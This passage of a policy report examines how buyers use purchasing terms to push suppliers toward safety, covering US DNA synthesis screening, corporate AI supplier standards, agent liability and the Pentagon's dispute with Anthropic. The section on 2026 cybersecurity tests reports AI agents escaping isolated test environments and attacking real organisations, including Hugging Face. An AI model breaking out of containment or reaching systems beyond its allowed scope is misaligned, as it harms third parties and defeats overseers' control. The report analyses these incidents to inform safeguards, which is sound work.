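On 5 May 2025, nine days after the purchasing condition was due to start, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He wanted stronger enforcement and a way to cover research that receives no federal money. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens falls into this category, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The officials missed the deadline by 15 months, and in the meantime suppliers did not know which rules would be kept. The old framework's stricter second stage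 was due on 13 October 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised.

### The replacement of November 2026

The White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding must now buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides with a tool that NIST, the federal standards institute, has verified.

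NIST will also test suppliers and screening tools by posing as an adversary, which should make false claims much riskier. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, under which two defence contractors paid $13m over their cybersecurity claims.

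The compliance condition shows why verification matters. Suppose a supplier has $20m in annual sales, a quarter of them to federally funded laboratories, and a 10% profit margin. It makes $500,000 a year in profit from those laboratories, nearly all of which would have to switch suppliers if it lost its certificate. If a supplier that only pretends to screen has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected loss is $50,000 a year, which might not pay for one part-time expert. If the chance is 90%, the expected loss rises to $450,000.

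NIST may not have enough money or staff to test suppliers this thoroughly. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s report on the policy, NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy worries that it has a lot to do in a short time. The Pentagon's programme struggled partly because there were too few assessors for about 70,000 companies. NIST's task looks more manageable because there are only hundreds of DNA suppliers and many can use the same verified tool.

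### Whether private buyers require screening

Some universities had purchasing rules before the federal government did. A 2022 California law requires the California State University system to write guidance that steers its purchases to DNA suppliers with safeguards, and asks the University of California to do the same. The University of California issued a purchasing memo in April 2023. Both systems acted after the legislature had intervened, so their actions are weak evidence that universities would adopt such rules unprompted.

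Drug companies would be more influential, since they are among the main buyers. Mehta and Hopkins, who want purchasing requirements to drive screening worldwide, give no example of a drug company that requires its suppliers to screen. Some may do so in private contracts, and many probably buy from large suppliers that screen anyway. But a drug company has little commercial reason to require screening, because it protects the public and doesn't improve the quality of the DNA the company buys.

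The government could reach some of these companies through their research grants. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged officials to apply the purchasing condition to the whole of any organisation that receives federal money, not just to the researchers who hold the grants. A drug company with one federally funded project would then have to buy all its DNA from approved suppliers.

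### The customer who shops elsewhere

Most of the levers in earlier sections aim to change a supplier's own dangerous conduct. With DNA, the danger comes from another customer, who has no federal grant to lose. The rule can stop an attack only if suppliers that want the laboratories' orders also screen orders from everyone else. NTI notes that nothing requires suppliers to do this, although running one system for all customers is probably simpler than running two.

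The rule's effect on suppliers depends on how much DNA federally funded laboratories buy. Mehta and Hopkins put the American share of world purchases at 30–40% and cite an estimate that federal money pays for 75% of the country's life-science research. If federal money also paid for 75% of the country's DNA purchases, these laboratories would account for roughly 23–30% of world demand. The real share is probably lower because drug companies buy so much with their own money, but even a 20% share would be enough to influence any large supplier.

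The 2024 US framework also influences suppliers in other countries. Eurofins Genomics, a European supplier, declares in *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* that it meets the framework. BGI and Tsingke, two major Chinese suppliers, belong to the IGSC, though they may have joined for other reasons. But a supplier with no American laboratories as customers loses no sales by ignoring the framework. Researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS that the suppliers they used did little or no screening.

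*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder of DNA security work. More than 80% of suppliers should screen, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, a malicious customer who chose a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being stopped, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from them and avoid screening altogether.

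Sentinel Bio therefore also wants it to be hard to tell which suppliers would let an order through. A purchasing rule somewhat undermines this, because honest buyers need to know which suppliers are certified, and that information also shows which ones aren't. The duty to report flagged orders helps, because customers are much more constrained when their first refused order may reach the FBI than when they can simply try again.

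Suppliers that do screen can also miss orders they should stop. In one test that Zakaria and colleagues describe, most of the suppliers, including most of the IGSC members among them, shipped material that screening was supposed to stop. Many of these companies could honestly have attested that they screened their orders, so the result strongly supports the testing that NIST is now supposed to do. The tests will need repeating as AI tools for designing biological sequences improve. Researchers reported a weakness of this kind in screening software in October 2025, and the software's makers issued fixes before the study appeared, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority.

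Benchtop synthesisers let users make DNA themselves instead of ordering it. The new policy requires new machines to block any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. It doesn't cover the many machines laboratories already own. Manufacturers may offer to buy these back or replace them, but they don't have to. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

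### From a purchasing rule to a law

Despite these gaps, the rule can help build the capacity that a wider system would need. A supplier that has bought software and hired experts to keep its federally funded customers can screen private orders for little extra money. Mehta and Hopkins expect the rule to create steady demand for companies that sell screening services, much as strict American drug standards helped create an industry of testing laboratories. Green building rules in Californian cities similarly increased local expertise, although private developers had more to gain from using that expertise than DNA suppliers have from screening private customers.

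The rule also gives suppliers a reason to support a law, because a company that has paid for certification would like its competitors to pay for it too. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter with the same aim, whose signatories include American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The new rule can't have caused all of this support, because some of it predates the November policy. Large companies may also welcome requirements that small competitors struggle to afford, a risk that Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge.

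Congress has two bipartisan bills on the subject. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 with Senator Amy Klobuchar's support, would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. It would cover every company that sells to American customers and would include audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. NIST's standards and tests for the purchasing rule could provide much of the technical basis for such a law.

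Governments can, however, require screening by law without first adopting a purchasing rule. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make every company selling synthetic DNA in the European Union screen its orders, with fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the law to be adopted in 2027. In the United States, almost 20 years passed between the first official recommendation of a purchasing condition and its planned start, and a later president can still revise the current policy without Congress.

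Even a law that covered every supplier would leave other ways to make a dangerous pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that people can alter DNA without ordering it from a supplier. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

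## What companies buying AI ask of their suppliers

Companies that buy AI have no rule like the government's DNA policy to follow, so each decides what to ask of its suppliers. Most of their contracts are private, but a few large buyers publish the standard terms they give every supplier.

### Microsoft's rules for AI suppliers

Microsoft sells AI but also buys AI systems from other firms. Its supplier programme covers companies worldwide that handle its confidential or personal data or use AI in their work for it, according to Microsoft's *SSPA* page. The AI requirements took effect in September 2024 (Schellman, *Microsoft’s SSPA Program Update*, 2025).

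Under Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), a supplier of AI systems must declare every year that it meets Microsoft's requirements, and must obtain independent assurance on the ones about AI. For that assurance, it can either hire an assessor to check it against Microsoft's own list or submit a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

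Microsoft's penalty is unusually automatic. A supplier that misses the 90-day deadline for its declaration goes from "Green" to "Red", and Microsoft can't process new orders covered by the programme until the supplier is Green again. The software checks the supplier's status before an order goes ahead, so Microsoft's purchasing staff can't overlook a bad result the way staff at Active, the sportswear company, did.

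The inspection behind that status is weaker. The supplier chooses and pays the assessor, as plants in Gujarat did when their auditors understated pollution. Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) requires the assessor to validate the supplier's own answers. The final letter may not list any unmet requirement, so the supplier has to correct every fault first. This encourages repairs, but Microsoft receives only clean letters. It can't tell a supplier that passed at once from one that needed months of work unless it asks for the assessor's test documents.

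The template lists 13 AI requirements on subjects such as risk assessment, monitoring, incident notices and failures in intended use. None of their titles refers to catastrophic misuse or loss of control, though a supplier could cover both in its risk assessment.

The March 2026 version also dropped an explicit requirement for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, according to Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026). Suppliers previously had to do this and address what they found before deployment. It was one of the few requirements on the list that would show how a system behaves under attack. But the same update banned certain uses of AI and extended independent assurance to firms that run AI systems as well as those that develop them.

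### JPMorgan Chase's rules

Banks have more experience checking their technology suppliers. In its *Minimum Control Requirements* (2022), JPMorgan Chase sets minimum controls that every supplier must build into its own policies, but accepts that there may be several ways to achieve each one.

The latest changes in JPMorgan Chase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) require suppliers to test their plans for recovering from the loss of staff, sites, software or subcontractors, and to tell the bank about serious weaknesses. Suppliers must also assess whether their subcontractors could recover, and hold them to the bank's requirements. The change log lists 20 areas of control, including several that did not change, and none is specifically about AI.

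JPMorgan Chase's *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws* (2026), a short letter dated 24 February, addresses AI separately. The bank asks providers to design their systems so that people don't mistake them for humans. It also asks for record keeping, human oversight, a way to label AI-generated content, and the CE mark that shows a product meets European rules. The bank says it relies on these features to meet its own legal obligations. The letter in effect passes regulation on to suppliers, and it will probably be useful for that. But a model with every feature on the list could still help someone design a biological weapon.

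JPMorgan Chase may ask frontier AI developers for more in its private contracts. It has also contributed to a newer standard, AIUC-1, which deals more directly with what AI systems do.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 test

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to a company's policies, governance and management processes for AI, while AIUC-1 applies to particular AI agents, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). (An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending emails or making payments. Schellman sells audits against both standards.)

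ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, like ISO 14001 for the environment. A certificate is evidence that a company has an organised way to identify and manage its AI risks, but not that any particular model is safe. A company whose risk process overlooks catastrophic misuse could probably still get one.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) develops AIUC-1, a standard with sections on privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. The company running it has to show that the agent can use only approved payment tools, within set limits, and that each use is recorded. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions or read restricted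 data. A failed attempt is much better evidence of security than a policy forbidding such actions. The standard calls for outside tests of this kind at least every quarter.

The division of work is less reassuring, because AIUC tests systems that it helped to prepare. Accredited outside auditors review the evidence, but AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. In the process that Schellman describes, which usually takes four to eight weeks, AIUC also helps the company fix the gaps it finds before the tests begin. AIUC acknowledges a commercial interest in companies buying outside assurance. Insurers are one counterweight, since they have begun to write policies based on the standard, according to an October 2026 opinion article in Observer. Because insurers have to pay claims, they have a reason to want strict tests.

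AIUC-1 calls for companies to "implement or document guardrails" against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. The catastrophic misuse requirement covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls* by Aguardic, which sells compliance software. But allowing companies to "document" guardrails sets a low bar. A firm that builds its refund agent on a frontier developer's model might meet the requirement by describing the developer's safeguards, without testing whether they work.

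Several other controls would help if an agent began to act against its user's wishes. The standard calls for limits on the agent's tools, records of its activity and a way for users to stop it. It also calls for a security breach response plan, which might include the ability to freeze the system. Records that nobody can alter unnoticed are optional, though investigators would especially need them if the agent had tried to hide what it did.

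All these controls apply to deployed agents. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone can't show that a particular deployment is safe. But a buyer also learns almost nothing from a well-controlled refund agent about how its developer handles a more capable model that it hasn't released.

A certificate can also become outdated quickly. AIUC wants companies to reassess an agent after a material change, such as a new model version, a new tool or wider permissions. If a supplier replaces the model in March, test results from January may no longer apply.

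### What buyers know to ask

Many buyers don't get as far as choosing between standards. In March 2026, techUK, a technology trade association, held a half-day workshop with AI sellers, procurement staff, lawyers and risk managers. techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) reports that buyers rarely ask for model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities, limits and test results, and that most procurement staff don't know how to interpret them.

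The participants also thought that sellers disclose too little, and that buyers lack the leverage or technical knowledge to demand more. Sellers sometimes switch on AI features in a customer's existing products without the customer's knowledge, so the customer can't attach safety conditions to them. Often no contract term covers these features.

These are impressions from one workshop, with no count of how many buyers make each request. Still, techUK represents many companies that sell technology, so it had little reason to exaggerate the complaint about sellers' disclosures.

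Buyers have to judge for themselves whether a model suits their organisation, even if they lack expertise. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for ways around their safeguards but, as Raconteur points out, it doesn't assess whether a model suits a particular organisation.

For catastrophic risks, it is sensible for buyers to ask suppliers for evidence of testing rather than do the tests themselves. A hospital can test whether an AI system misreads prescriptions, but it can't competently test whether the same model would help someone make a pathogen, and it would be dangerous for thousands of hospitals to try. The hospital could more usefully ask the developer which outside body tested for this, what it found, and whether the developer fixed any problems before release.

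### Who pays when an agent causes harm

AI suppliers also set terms for their customers. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one of the largest AI providers, which it doesn't name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

This makes some sense because the customer decides what an agent can reach. In an incident described in National Law Review, an agent reportedly got into an account through code that a customer of the hosting platform had left exposed. The platform itself was reportedly not compromised. But the customer has no control over how the developer trained the model.

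Suppose 1,000 customers each face a 1% yearly chance that an agent will cost them $1m. Their expected losses total $10m a year. If the developer could halve the chance by spending $2m a year on better training, the developer and its customers together would be $3m a year better off. But if the customers bear all the losses, the developer gains from spending the $2m only if they would pay more for a safer agent or leave over an unsafe one. Terms like these therefore make customers' leverage more important, but many customers have little of it.

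National Law Review advises buyers to limit what AI agents may do without approval and negotiate for audit rights, incident notices and control over changes to the model. It also argues that a seller shouldn't advertise agents as ready for business while disclaiming meaningful responsibility for what they do. Most buyers at techUK's workshop would probably struggle to get these terms.

A contract can't take away the rights of people who didn't sign it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to what its chatbot had told a customer. Florida's attorney general and a non-profit have both sued OpenAI, partly over its agents' conduct. Hacking laws are harder to apply because they generally require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and the company running an agent may not know what the agent is doing.

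The AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate bill announced on 1 October 2026, is meant to close this gap. According to Dickinson Wright, it could expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when an agent hacks something. If it passes, companies will have a stronger reason to vet the agents they buy, much as legal liability encouraged oil companies to vet tankers.

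### How much one customer matters

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $65bn by the end of July. Even a company that spends $100m a year on Anthropic's models would provide only about 0.15% of that revenue.

Under the compliance condition, such a customer can achieve little alone. Suppose it pays a developer $100m a year, and serving it costs the developer $50m in computing and support. The developer would lose $50m in yearly profit if the customer left. If the customer has a 0.5 chance of detecting a breach and a 0.2 chance of then leaving, the developer's expected loss is $5m a year. Avoiding that loss might cover the cost of a better incident report, but not of a control that costs $500m a year, such as delaying new models until outside testers have finished.

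A group of enforcing customers could do much better. The table shows how much yearly spending they would need to control for the $500m to be worthwhile, assuming the same 50% profit on lost sales and revenue of $65bn.

| Chance of detection | Chance of leaving | Spending needed | Share of revenue | Customers of $100m each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | $10bn | 15% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | $2.5bn | 4% | 25 |
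| 0.05 | 0.8 | $25bn | 38% | 250 |

The second row is encouraging, since 25 determined companies is a plausible number. The third row is probably more accurate for risks that arise inside the developer. Customers can't see how a developer trains and tests its models, so they mostly learn about problems when the developer discloses them.

The developer may also be able to replace the lost sales. If it is short of computing capacity, it can sell the capacity that one customer gives up to another that is waiting. Replacing three quarters of the lost sales would raise the number of customers in the second row from 25 to 100.

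The threat to leave also depends on having a safer supplier to switch to. If a company left OpenAI because OpenAI's agents had broken into another firm's systems, it could switch to Anthropic, but Anthropic's models have done so too. A cloud company that resells a developer's models has more leverage than an ordinary customer, because it may account for a far larger share of the developer's sales. But it also earns money from those sales, so it would lose revenue if it carried out the threat.

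### Tests that reached real companies

Several AI models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests in 2026. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated internal test through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A commentary in SC Media reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the intrusion. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a research model it used only internally, according to Dickinson Wright.

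Other incidents involved Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for their developers. One of its test environments had internet access when it was supposed to have none. OpenAI has described a test in which a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real site as if it were part of the exercise.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models, running in outside firms' test environments, had reached real systems. In one, the model published a malicious software package that real computers downloaded. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Irregular later said that the incidents its customers had disclosed all came from the same fault in one test scenario.

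Ordinary contract terms probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had bought the research model. Microsoft's guide describes AI developers as firms whose systems "will be provided to Microsoft", which may not cover models that stay in the laboratory. A typical incident clause requires notice when the customer's data is exposed, but the victim here was not the customer.

A customer could only have covered this conduct by setting conditions on the developer as a company. For example, a bank might require the developer to test agents capable of cyberattacks only in environments that an outside specialist has tried and failed to break out of. It might also require notice within three days if any of the developer's models, released or not, gains unauthorised access to an outside system. Buyers in other industries make similar demands. The clothing companies buying from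 factories in Bangladesh cared whether the whole building was safe, including the floors that sewed for other brands.

The first condition might not have prevented the attack, since the specialist could also have missed the unknown flaw. Under the second, customers would at least have learned promptly of a danger their contracts didn't otherwise cover. The second condition would also make the penalty more credible, because customers can't threaten to leave over a problem they never hear about.

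### What developers could have asked of their testers

The developers were the buyers in the tests with Irregular, and they probably had far more leverage over Irregular than their own customers have over them. Only a few companies train frontier models, so losing one as a client would badly hurt a specialist testing firm.

SC Media's commentary recommends three terms for buyers of such tests. The testing firm should keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment and its network settings. It should notify every customer whose tests used a faulty environment, even if it discovered the fault while working for someone else. It should also be able to identify, on request, which of a customer's past runs the fault affected.

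These terms are sensible, but they mostly help after something has gone wrong. A developer could also have asked the tester to take two preventive steps. Before each run, the tester could try to connect to the internet from inside the environment and cancel the test if the connection worked. This would probably have revealed the open connection. The tester could also give fictional targets web addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing so that no real website can have one. This would have stopped a made-up name from leading to a real site. Both steps are easy enough for the developer to repeat itself.

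Checking a random sample of runs, which worked well for Gujarat's pollution reports, would have done little here. A sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of the three bad runs among the 141,000. For failures this rare, the developer needs software that monitors every run and raises an alarm when an agent contacts an unexpected address.

The incidents also show the danger of many buyers relying on one inspector. AIUC warns that depending on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". Each developer may have thought its check was independent, yet one faulty scenario caused trouble for several of Irregular's customers. European regulators found the same kind of dependence when they combined banks' lists of technology suppliers. AI developers could look for it by telling one another which test environments they use.

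### Proposals for common requirements

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They also urged every organisation that develops, tests or uses such systems to adopt strong containment immediately.

The opinion article in Observer responds that the largest corporate buyers shouldn't wait for the international body. Its author, who advises companies on the subject, wants major banks, health systems and retailers to agree on minimum requirements, within the limits of competition law, and put them in their next AI contracts. Sellers would have to provide independent test results, give buyers access to evidence after an incident, and correct failures. Buyers could suspend a system until the seller corrected the failure.

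The article also suggests a shared, anonymous record of AI incidents. Banks have pooled records of their operational losses since 2002 through the association ORX, whose database now holds more than a million events. Insurers could add pressure, as they did when they made an extra login check a condition of cyber insurance.

Buyers that asked for common terms would have more leverage than a single customer, and the table above suggests that a fairly small group could matter if its members were willing to leave their supplier. But the proposed test results concern the buyer's "intended deployment". A bank would learn from them whether an agent moves money without permission, and would learn little about the developer's unreleased models. To reduce catastrophic risk, a group would have to add terms that don't protect its own members in particular, and its members have little financial reason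 to use their leverage on those.

PACT AI, launched in summer 2026, brings together companies that use AI, insurers, technical experts and civil society groups to work on independent verification. Its members include the National Retail Federation, Mount Sinai Health System and Denver Health, but membership is not evidence that they will adopt common requirements or keep to them. The Observer article acknowledges that the group is at an early stage and that its value depends on members doing both.

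Buyers would also have to decide what kind of evidence to accept. One option is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a 2024 course project, Nicolai proposed safety cases for government purchases of AI because they make the developer answer a simple question: "How do you know that your system is safe enough?"

A safety case could work better than a checklist for AI, because nobody yet has a settled list of what to check. A developer's safety case for a cyberattack test might rest on the claim that the agents can't reach the internet. A good reviewer would ask how the developer knows this, when it last tried to break out of the test environment itself, and what would limit the damage if the claim were false. Those questions would have been useful before each of the 2026 incidents, even though no checklist could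 have included the unknown flaw.

Buyers will have difficulty finding someone to review a safety case. Those who can't interpret a model card won't be able to find the weak step in a 200-page safety case, and they could trust a persuasive one more than they should. A buyer group could pay a few specialists to review each developer's safety case once for all its members. The specialists should report to the group and take no money from the developers.

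### Whether customers act on safety

The effect of these contracts depends on whether customers would suspend a supplier. Large buyers sometimes act after ordinary security failures, as JPMorgan Chase did when it isolated some of its suppliers.

Companies also decide not to use some AI systems, though these decisions are harder to count. AIUC notes that the Financial Stability Board's draft report on AI in finance includes an example. AIUC asked the board to add another, in which an institution restricted, delayed or rejected a system because the evidence or controls were inadequate. Not deploying a system protects a bank, but it puts little pressure on the developer if the bank keeps buying the developer's other products.

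Revenue figures suggest that the incidents didn't drive away large numbers of customers. After the July attack on Hugging Face, news reports put OpenAI's annual revenue rate at more than $40bn in mid-August 2026 and, according to Axios's unnamed sources, near $70bn in late September. If these figures are roughly right, customers as a whole were spending much more on OpenAI's models than before. Some may still have left or delayed a purchase, which would be hard to see in a fast-growing total.

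OpenAI did change its behaviour. In its defence against one of the lawsuits, it points out that it slowed development and held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards. Pressure from customers may have contributed, but so may the lawsuits, the threat of regulation and the company's alarm at what its agents had done. Active recorded its reason for dropping each factory, and PACT AI could ask its members to record why they drop AI systems and publish the totals every year.

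## Governments as buyers of AI

Few private customers buy enough to make an AI developer add safeguards. The American military buys on a much larger scale, and in early 2026 it used its position as a buyer to press Anthropic to remove some of its safeguards.

### A contract with two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200m, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The department mainly used a version called Claude Gov. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that choose and kill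 their targets on their own).

These restrictions were only written promises. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and it could not alter a model or switch it off after delivery. Its position was much like that of a buyer that has a code of conduct for its suppliers but no right to audit them.

In autumn 2025 the department planned to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" by the military and its contractors. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. The requirement is a procurement lever like the others in this report, except that it removes a supplier's safeguards.

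Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

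### The order to stop

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave heavy users such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

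Agencies obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model on its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

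OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours. It said the contract allowed the models to be used for any lawful purpose, but that OpenAI would run them in its own cloud, keep its own safety systems and have security-cleared staff involved. It also said the agreement ruled out using the models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, and it added more explicit wording on surveillance a few days later. If this account is right, the department accepted limits from OpenAI on the same two subjects over which it had blacklisted another supplier. OpenAI's limits seem to have relied more on existing law, which may be why the department accepted them. In an internal memo obtained by the press, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, and outsiders can't check either company's account because the full contract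 is not public.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The government's main argument is that control over the military belongs to elected leaders and the officials they appoint. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said this control belongs to them, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported in April. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, told the court that Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. A commander under attack might not have time to call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation, though Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

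Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and based his argument on what he knew about the product. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

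The argument about reliability is easier to accept from a company, because a developer often knows more than its customer about how a model fails. That argument should weaken as models improve and the military does more of its own testing. A developer has no special authority over what surveillance law should be, but like any supplier it can decline to sell for purposes it objects to. The government's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop unrelated companies from buying from Anthropic.

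According to the radio station WFMD, the department also said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two restrictions would have ruled out little that it wanted to do. The two sides were mostly fighting over who would settle borderline cases and whether the department could change its mind later without asking.

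Both restrictions are somewhat related to catastrophic risk. In an essay that January, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which could threaten humanity's long-term future if it lasted. Unreliable autonomous weapons might also escalate a war. Neither restriction concerned engineered pathogens or a model that escapes its developer's control.

### Two courts and two definitions

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. Her evidence included an email about a new contract that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March,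 the day after the designation, in which he wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The other designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the two courts could differ because they applied different laws. The law in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic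 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas reasoned that a company able to enforce its contract terms through training might cause a critical defence system to "fail to engage". The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors must now agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled national security threats.

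The majority's fear is hard to reconcile with some facts in Lin's ruling. A delivered model doesn't change, an update means replacing the whole model, and the department and its cloud providers test each new one before use. The government stopped claiming that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But testing can miss hidden behaviour, and the department would face that problem with any developer's model. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply an altered version.

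This definition could matter for catastrophic risk because developers train their models to refuse some dangerous requests. The court cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks. In one known case, from 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version refused some prompts. Lin's ruling does not describe the prompts, but a model trained not to help anyone make a pathogen would probably refuse some of a disease agency's legitimate questions. On the majority's reading, such a safeguard could count towards a finding of supply chain risk. Anthropic and the agency found a better solution by adjusting access for an expert user while keeping the safeguard for everyone else.

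National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the Act against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* says contractors may also become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. If they do, the public will hear about fewer cases in which a government customer wanted safeguards removed.

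The Washington designation remains in force. The department can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but contractors may use it elsewhere, and the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November.

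Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence for that forecast without a count of similar cases in which the court let the panel's ruling stand.

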